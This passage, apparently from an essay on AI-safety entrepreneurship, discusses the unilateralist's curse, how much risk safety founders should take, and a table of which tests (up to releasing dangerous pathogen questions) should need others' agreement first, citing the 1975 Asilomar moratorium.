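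The main objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further. It argues that conformity, punishment and the loss of funding already discourage people enough from acting alone, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule.

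That is good advice for most of what founders do, since they don't need a vote to interview a developer. But the harm from the pathogen questions is specific, and no one can take them back once they are published. A commenter on the post sensibly suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Founders can form their own view of whether a release is safe and still let a group decide whether to make it.

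### Should safety founders take risks?

Kidd's essay started a dispute about how bold founders should be. He argued that status, pay and access to advisers in AI safety mostly go to researchers, and that the cautious people who worry most about AI are often not the sort to start companies. He therefore wanted the field to encourage founders. He admitted a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself.

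A commenter called Cleo replied that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors can lose only what they put in, while one huge success can pay for dozens of failures, so they like founders who gamble. In AI safety, the potential harm is as unlimited as the benefit, so funding many gambles doesn't guarantee a good result on average.

Kidd thought it was quite hard for a start-up to do enough harm to outweigh its expected benefits, because so many people already work on making AI more capable. He named two exceptions, a new company building frontier models and a toxic advocacy group, and thought firms selling training environments might be a third. He knew of only two such firms that had come out of the AI safety field, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety.

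For those two firms to cancel out the other 150, each would have to do 75 times as much harm as the average organisation does good. How reassuring this is depends on which organisations belong on the list. Another critic had said that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, but Kidd's list of successful founders left them out. Someone who thinks those companies have made a catastrophe more likely will find a factor of 75 easy to believe, while someone who thinks Anthropic has made one less likely will count Anthropic as a benefit.

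Smaller projects can also backfire. One commenter helped MIRI recruit through workshops from 2018 to 2020. Their clearest effect on any participant was that the person left a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. Kidd estimated that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni work at leading AI companies on making models more capable.

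Part of the disagreement is about what "risk" means. A founder who gives up a salary for a plan with a 6 per cent chance of success is mostly risking her own time and a funder's money. Kidd is right that the field needs people who will do that, because most good ideas look unlikely at first. But releasing dangerous material risks other people's lives, and Cleo's argument is stronger there. A founder can be bold with her own time and a funder's money while still being cautious about endangering others.

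### Which tests need agreement first

The non-profit could sort its tests by whether it can undo them:

| Test | Can the founders undo it? | Who should agree first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask developers about past delays | Mostly, as a clumsy interview does little damage | Nobody else |
| Run harmless questions on a company's model | Yes, by stopping | That company |
| Show an official an unfinished result | Only partly, because she may repeat it | Someone who works with her, and other groups that rely on her |
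| Give a company the real pathogen questions | No, because it could keep a copy | Biosecurity specialists, and any group that shares the questions |
| Publish the questions or sell them for training | No | Specialists, and a majority of the groups that could do the same |

Getting agreement can be slow. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. A founder might reasonably wait several months for agreement before publishing the pathogen questions, but not before interviewing a developer.

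The founders also have to decide whom to ask. If they ask only groups that have already written such questions, they will miss people who decided the questions were too dangerous to write, which would bias the vote towards release.
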